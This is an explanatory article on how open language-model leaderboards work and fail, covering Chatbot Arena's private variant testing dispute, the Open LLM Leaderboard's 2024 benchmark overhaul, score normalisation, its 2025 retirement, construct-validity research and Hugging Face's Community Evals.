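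Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose a compromise in which a benchmark's owner keeps the questions and answers secret but publishes what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college entrance test, works roughly this way. But secrecy means outsiders must trust the owner's marking, and Truong and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when a company both runs a private test and sells services to the developers it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises similar concerns about data companies that run hidden evaluations.

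Hidden test questions work better for open-weight models than for closed ones. A tester can run an open-weight model on private machines, so its developer never sees the questions, but testing a closed model means sending them to the model's owner, who could keep them. A hidden test also needs a limit on submissions, because a developer who can submit many variants and see every score can still pick one that scored well by chance. Hugging Face kept private and regularly renewed tests for other leaderboards that it built with partners, and in June 2024 it replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks with harder public ones.

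### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions. Users enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Developers can still benefit by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the results of such tests. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, which does not name the company, it then made one model public, which ranked second.

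To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them, so a developer who published only the higher score would gain 17 points without improving the model. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the Arena, objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the best of several noisy results is what creates a selection effect. The reply is stronger on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from private testing, and their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.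 LMArena pointed out that the result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own ranking. LMArena said that any developer could test variants privately if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

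The Open LLM Leaderboard had no such remedy. It gave every model the same questions, so a model that scored well by luck kept that score for as long as the benchmark was in use, and rerunning the test would only have reproduced it.

### Risk documentation

Competition for rank may also have affected how developers described their models. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) studied 789 models that had public training data and appeared on the first version of the leaderboard. Only 8.7% of the description pages covered the model's risks, biases and limitations.

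Chakraborti and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in a model's average score was associated with 53.4% lower odds that its page documented risks. They controlled for model size, team size, popularity, the number of leaderboard attempts and whether the maintainers had flagged the model, among other things. In a larger sample of about 7,100 Hugging Face models, by contrast, developers who reported an evaluation were more likely to document risks. Chakraborti and colleagues think a contest over accuracy alone can weaken accountability. Their data can't establish that cause, since people who chase rankings may be less inclined to write documentation in the first place. The result is also limited because only about 70 models had any risk documentation.

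## The 2024 overhaul, the 2025 retirement and the replacements

In June 2024 Hugging Face gave three reasons for replacing all six benchmarks on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The first was saturation, which happens when the leading models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Models were reaching the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Second, some newer models had apparently trained on questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Third, some of the benchmarks contained errors. Other researchers had found mistakes in MMLU's answer key, and the code for GSM8K cut off a model's answer at the first colon, which lowered the scores of models that explained their working at length.

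### Six new benchmarks

The second version used these tests:

- MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge, as MMLU did, but with up to ten options per question instead of four and more questions that need reasoning.
- GPQA consists of biology, physics and chemistry questions that specialists wrote to be very hard for anyone outside the field.
- MuSR consists of puzzles about 1,000 words long, such as murder mysteries.
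- MATH Level 5, also called MATH-Hard, is the hardest part of a collection of competition problems.
- IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as using no capital letters.
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of 23 varied tasks, from working out logical expressions to detecting sarcasm.

Wolf is one of five authors named on a draft of the announcement, *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2024), which explains how they chose the tests. They wanted tests that experts had reviewed or researchers already used widely, that code could score fairly, and that models had not yet trained on. They considered many others, but computing time limited them to six and ruled out any test that needs a second model as judge.

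Two of these criteria caused trouble later. To avoid contamination, the team relied on GPQA's access controls and on what it called the "youth" of MuSR and MMLU-Pro, but those two benchmarks would not stay new for long on a ranking with millions of visitors. The team also saw MATH's strict answer format as an advantage because it made marking simple. Because of that format, the code rejected correct answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models until the rescoring of February 2025.

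### Normalised scores

The second version also changed how the leaderboard combined the six results. A model that guesses on a two-choice test will get about 50%, while one that guesses on a written maths test will get about 0, so a plain average gives credit for guessing on some tests and not on others. Hugging Face therefore rescaled each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

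normalised score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

A maintainer explained to Ilyasch2 in *Raw results to normalized results* that the leaderboard sets any score below the guessing level to 0. If a benchmark has parts with different numbers of options, the leaderboard rescales each part before averaging them. In MuSR, for instance, guessing gives 50% on the murder mysteries and 20% on the questions about where objects are.

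Hugging Face illustrated the change with two invented models, A and B.

| | Written test (guessing gives 0) | Two-choice test (guessing gives 50) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 0 | 52 | 26 |
| B, raw | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| A, normalised | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B, normalised | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Model A leads on raw scores and Model B on normalised ones. The normalised order makes sense because B could solve some problems on the first test, while neither model did meaningfully better than chance on the second. But this order depends on the rule for scores below chance. Without it, B would get −20 on the second test and an average of −5, and A would still lead.

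Normalising also changes how much each benchmark counts. One raw point above guessing is worth 2 normalised points on a two-choice test, 1.33 on a four-choice test such as GPQA, 1.11 on a ten-choice test and 1 on a written test. The extra weight depends on the number of answer options, so the maintainer Alina Lozovskaia was only partly right when she told InfoQ, in *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024), that the method gives more weight to harder benchmarks. MATH Level 5 was one of the two hardest tests and got no extra weight.

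In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic soon pointed out that about 17% of MMLU-Pro's questions have fewer than ten options, so guessing scores higher than the 10% used as the baseline in the normalization formula. A maintainer agreed. The mistake made every model's score slightly too high, but it could not change the order of models on MMLU-Pro, since the same formula applied to all of them.

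Another user, schnell18, could not reproduce Llama-2-7B's published scores from its public results file. In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, schnell18 reported that the leaderboard gave the model 25.19 on IFEval, while the file contained only 18.48 and 31.89, from two ways of counting success. A second user worked out that 25.19 was the average of the two. schnell18 also got 18.61 instead of 9.57 on MMLU-Pro, but that was schnell18's mistake. Subtracting the 10% expected from guessing and rescaling gives 9.57. The data and most of the code were open, but a careful user still had to guess at part of the final arithmetic.

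### The new ranking

Qwen2-72B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first with an average of 43.02. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct was second with 36.67. Some models rose or fell by as many as 59 places, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Challenging Human-Level Models*, although five of the old top ten kept fairly stable positions. Scores were much lower than before, which again left room to tell strong models apart.

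Comparing the two versions also exposed some doubtful scores. Several models from the Chinese company 01.AI had scored 0 on GSM8K because of the colon fault but did reasonably well on MATH Level 5. Other models had scored high on GSM8K but got almost nothing on MATH Level 5, which could be due to contamination or the strict answer format. Hugging Face noticed that chat models sometimes scored far below their base models, and suggested that chat training might damage mathematical ability by making models too wordy. The 2025 rescoring makes this inference look risky.

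The same caution applies less to GPQA, where models only had to choose an option. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 and its base version 19.67, which convert to raw scores of roughly 29% and 40%. Guessing gives 25%. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had caused the model to lose some expert knowledge.

### Why the leaderboard closed

The second version stopped taking submissions on March 13, 2025, after less than nine months, with results for 4,576 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), summarises the reasons in Fourrier's closing notice. Models were getting better at reasoning and at multi-step agentic tasks, abilities that the six benchmarks did not assess. This was a concern about validity, as the maintainers no longer thought the tests covered what mattered. The scores were still comparable,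 and the new answer checker had made the maths scores fairer than they were a month earlier.

The next day the user burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended four others: Chatbot Arena, OpenVLM for models that handle images, RewardBench for the reward models used in training, and GAIA for agents. The user thought sharing the work among many groups was more sustainable than relying on one company.

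One reader replied angrily that these rankings mostly contained the big providers' own models, which left independent developers with nothing to measure themselves against. A developer, Quazim0t0, thanked the team for a ranking that had given newcomers "a lot of incentive and information", remembered reaching 112th place, and asked how to test models privately. The first reader's complaint was fair, because only Chatbot Arena, of the four suggestions, ranked general chat models, and it needed human votes. Developers could still download the Harness for free, but Hugging Face had been providing free computing as well.

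### Separate abilities or general strength

The leaderboard left behind an unusually large set of results, which Kearns used to examine what the scores measured. Kearns argues that a mathematics benchmark is evidence of a specific mathematical ability only if its scores correlate with those of other mathematics benchmarks, and more strongly than with scores on a geography quiz. If all the tests correlate equally with one another, the results may reflect only general performance.

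Earlier research had suggested this. Kearns describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who took 3,862 models from the leaderboard's first version and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues had studied 29 models on Stanford's HELM. The largest factor they found had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, the usual measure of its size.

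Kearns took the accuracy of 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks. In ordinary factor analysis, each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error. Kearns added model size as something that influences those abilities, and assumed that scores rise with size along an S-shaped curve. For one task, where guessing gives a score of c between 0 and 1, the simplest form of that curve is

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

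Here n is the number of parameters, β is the value of log n at which a model gets halfway from guessing to a perfect score, and α sets how steep the rise is. Subtracting c and dividing by 1 − c gives the leaderboard's normalised score on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two methods correct for guessing in the same way.

Without size in the analysis, one dominant factor appeared, which seemed to be mostly a stand-in for size. When Kearns added size, that factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted better on measures that penalise needless complexity. The remaining ability estimates also predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than a rival method did.

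A high average on the leaderboard may therefore mainly reflect a model's size, which buyers could have learned from its description page. But size explained only about a quarter of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, and a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to about half. Better training data could account for some of the rest. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, with about 13 billion parameters, came third in the new ranking of June 2024, ahead of models several times larger. Kearns analysed only BBH, so the thesis does not establish whether a very different test such as IFEval measures something distinct. Hugging Face had found that results on MMLU-Pro and BBH agreed fairly well, but that not all six benchmarks were closely correlated.

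Comparing models of similar size removes much of the problem. The angry commenter under burtenshaw's post had similarly asked for a separate ranking for the big models.

### Wolf's criticism of exams

Wolf was also moving away from general knowledge tests. Nolan reports that at the London conference in May 2025, Wolf said it was "getting hard to tell what the best model is" and that academic benchmarks such as MMLU were mostly saturated. Wolf also pointed out that two models with the same score on an academic benchmark are not necessarily the same. Wolf wanted these benchmarks to be followed by tests of agency, which would give models tasks to carry out, and by tests specific to each use.

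Harder questions can fix saturation, at least for a while, but they would not resolve an objection Wolf raised in March 2025. Wolf's essay *The Einstein AI model* criticises Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two very difficult benchmarks, because experts already know the answers to their questions. Wolf had always been a top student who could predict what examiners would ask, and was shocked to become a "mediocre researcher" during a PhD. In Wolf's view, science advances when someone asks a question nobody else has thought of, and an exam with an answer key cannot test for that.

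Wolf wants to see whether models can challenge what they learned in training, reason boldly from counterfactual assumptions, draw general proposals from tiny hints and ask questions that open new lines of research. In his essay, he suggests testing a model on a recent discovery it should not know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. He admits this is difficult, since most models train on nearly everything people have written, and calls the design of such a test an open question.

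Open weights would help with part of it, because a model that someone downloaded before a discovery cannot have learned about the discovery since. Marking would be much harder. The leaderboard's team had picked tests that simple code could mark, but such code can't judge whether a question is original. Human experts could, but they might disagree, and a second panel might not reproduce the first panel's scores. The leaderboard's methods are therefore least suited to measuring the ability that Wolf most wants to measure.

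### Benchmarks from a user's own documents

Hugging Face had a more practical option for testing models for particular uses. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025), which Wolf co-authored, presented free software that writes a benchmark from documents the user supplies. A hospital, for example, could supply its treatment guidelines and find out which model answers questions about them best.

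According to OpenEvals' project page, *Your Bench*, the software reads PDF, web or text files, summarises them and has a language model write questions. Some questions can be answered from one passage, while others require several. The user then puts the questions to different models and compares the results. The software's lead developer, sumukshashidhar, called it a first attempt and "rough around the edges" in *Yourbench*.

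To test the method, the researchers recreated seven subject areas of MMLU from short source texts. Running the models for this cost less than $15 in total, according to the *YourBench* abstract. A chart on the project page shows that the new questions were harder than the originals but ranked the models in the same order.

Agreement with MMLU is a useful check that the generated questions aren't nonsense, but it is weaker evidence that they measure knowledge of a particular subject. If a general factor explains most of the variation between models, almost any sensible test will rank a mixed group of them in much the same way. A ranking that differed from MMLU's and predicted which model does better work at the hospital would be more interesting to the hospital.

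Fresh questions about private documents greatly reduce the risk of contamination, but they also make scores harder to compare. Two hospitals with different guidelines will get scores that can't be compared, and running the software twice on the same guidelines may produce different questions. A user who wants a reproducible score has to save and share the questions, and outsiders can't check the result if the documents are confidential.

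### Community Evals

On February 4, 2026, Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) introduced a successor to the public ranking, in which others run the tests and Hugging Face's site collects the scores. By then the best models scored above 91% on MMLU and 94% on GSM8K, and papers, model pages and evaluation sites still gave different scores for the same model.

The owner of a benchmark defines how to run the test in a file on its dataset page. A model's developer reports the score in a file on the model's page. Anyone else can propose a score for any model through a pull request, which is a suggested change to the model's files, and the site labels that score "community" while the request is open. The benchmark's page gathers these scores into a leaderboard.

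Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* documentation requires a score file to give the benchmark, the task and the result. The date, the source and notes on the settings are optional. A score gets a "verified" badge if it carries a valid token showing that the evaluation ran on HF Jobs, Hugging Face's computing service, with the Inspect AI software. The badge is good evidence that the run took place and that the developer did not simply type in a number. It does not show that a second person repeated the test, that the model had never seen the questions, or that the benchmark measures anything useful.

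One team ran every model on the old leaderboard with the same code, whereas the new ones can list a verified run next to a figure copied from a company's paper. Hugging Face says that reported results must match the benchmark's definition, but it doesn't require proof of this for scores without the badge. The new leaderboards are therefore less reliable for comparing models than the old one, unless the reader looks only at verified scores or checks the sources.

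Developers also have more control over what appears. A model's developer can remove a disputed score by closing its pull request, and a benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from their table. The site keeps a history of changes, so a reader who searches it may be able to find a removed score, but a casual visitor will not see it.

Even a full definition may not make a result repeatable. The documentation's sample file for Humanity's Last Exam has OpenAI's o3-mini, a closed model, judge whether each answer is right. If OpenAI changes or withdraws that model, nobody will be able to repeat the marking exactly. The old leaderboard didn't have this problem because it had avoided judge models to save computing time.

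The new system only partly meets the needs of the independent developers who missed the old ranking. They can publish scores on their own pages, but nobody runs the tests for them. Benchmark leaderboards also show only base models by default, so most merges and fine-tuned variants do not appear unless the owner changes a setting.

Hugging Face acknowledged that the system would not solve saturation, stop people from training models on test questions or close the gap between benchmark scores and real use, but said it would show who had tested what, how and when.

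In July 2026 its documentation, *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*, explained how to download the rankings, combine several benchmarks in one file and display a leaderboard on another website. The documentation for submitting scores calls the feature a work in progress, and benchmark owners must ask Hugging Face to add them to an approved list.

Outside researchers have supplied some of the missing detail. The EvalEval Coalition built a tool that sends results from *Every Eval Ever*, its common format for evaluation records, to Hugging Face's model pages with a link to the full record. Its guide, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, counts about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, though the tool handles only four benchmarks so far. The coalition's own "verified" mark means that an organisation submitted the numbers through its official account. Readers could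 easily confuse it with Hugging Face's badge, which concerns how the test ran.

The guide uses LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores from the 2023 dispute to explain why such records matter. Before submitting a score, the tool looks for existing scores for the same model and task and flags any that differ. It cannot determine which score is right, so a person has to review the list and approve each batch.
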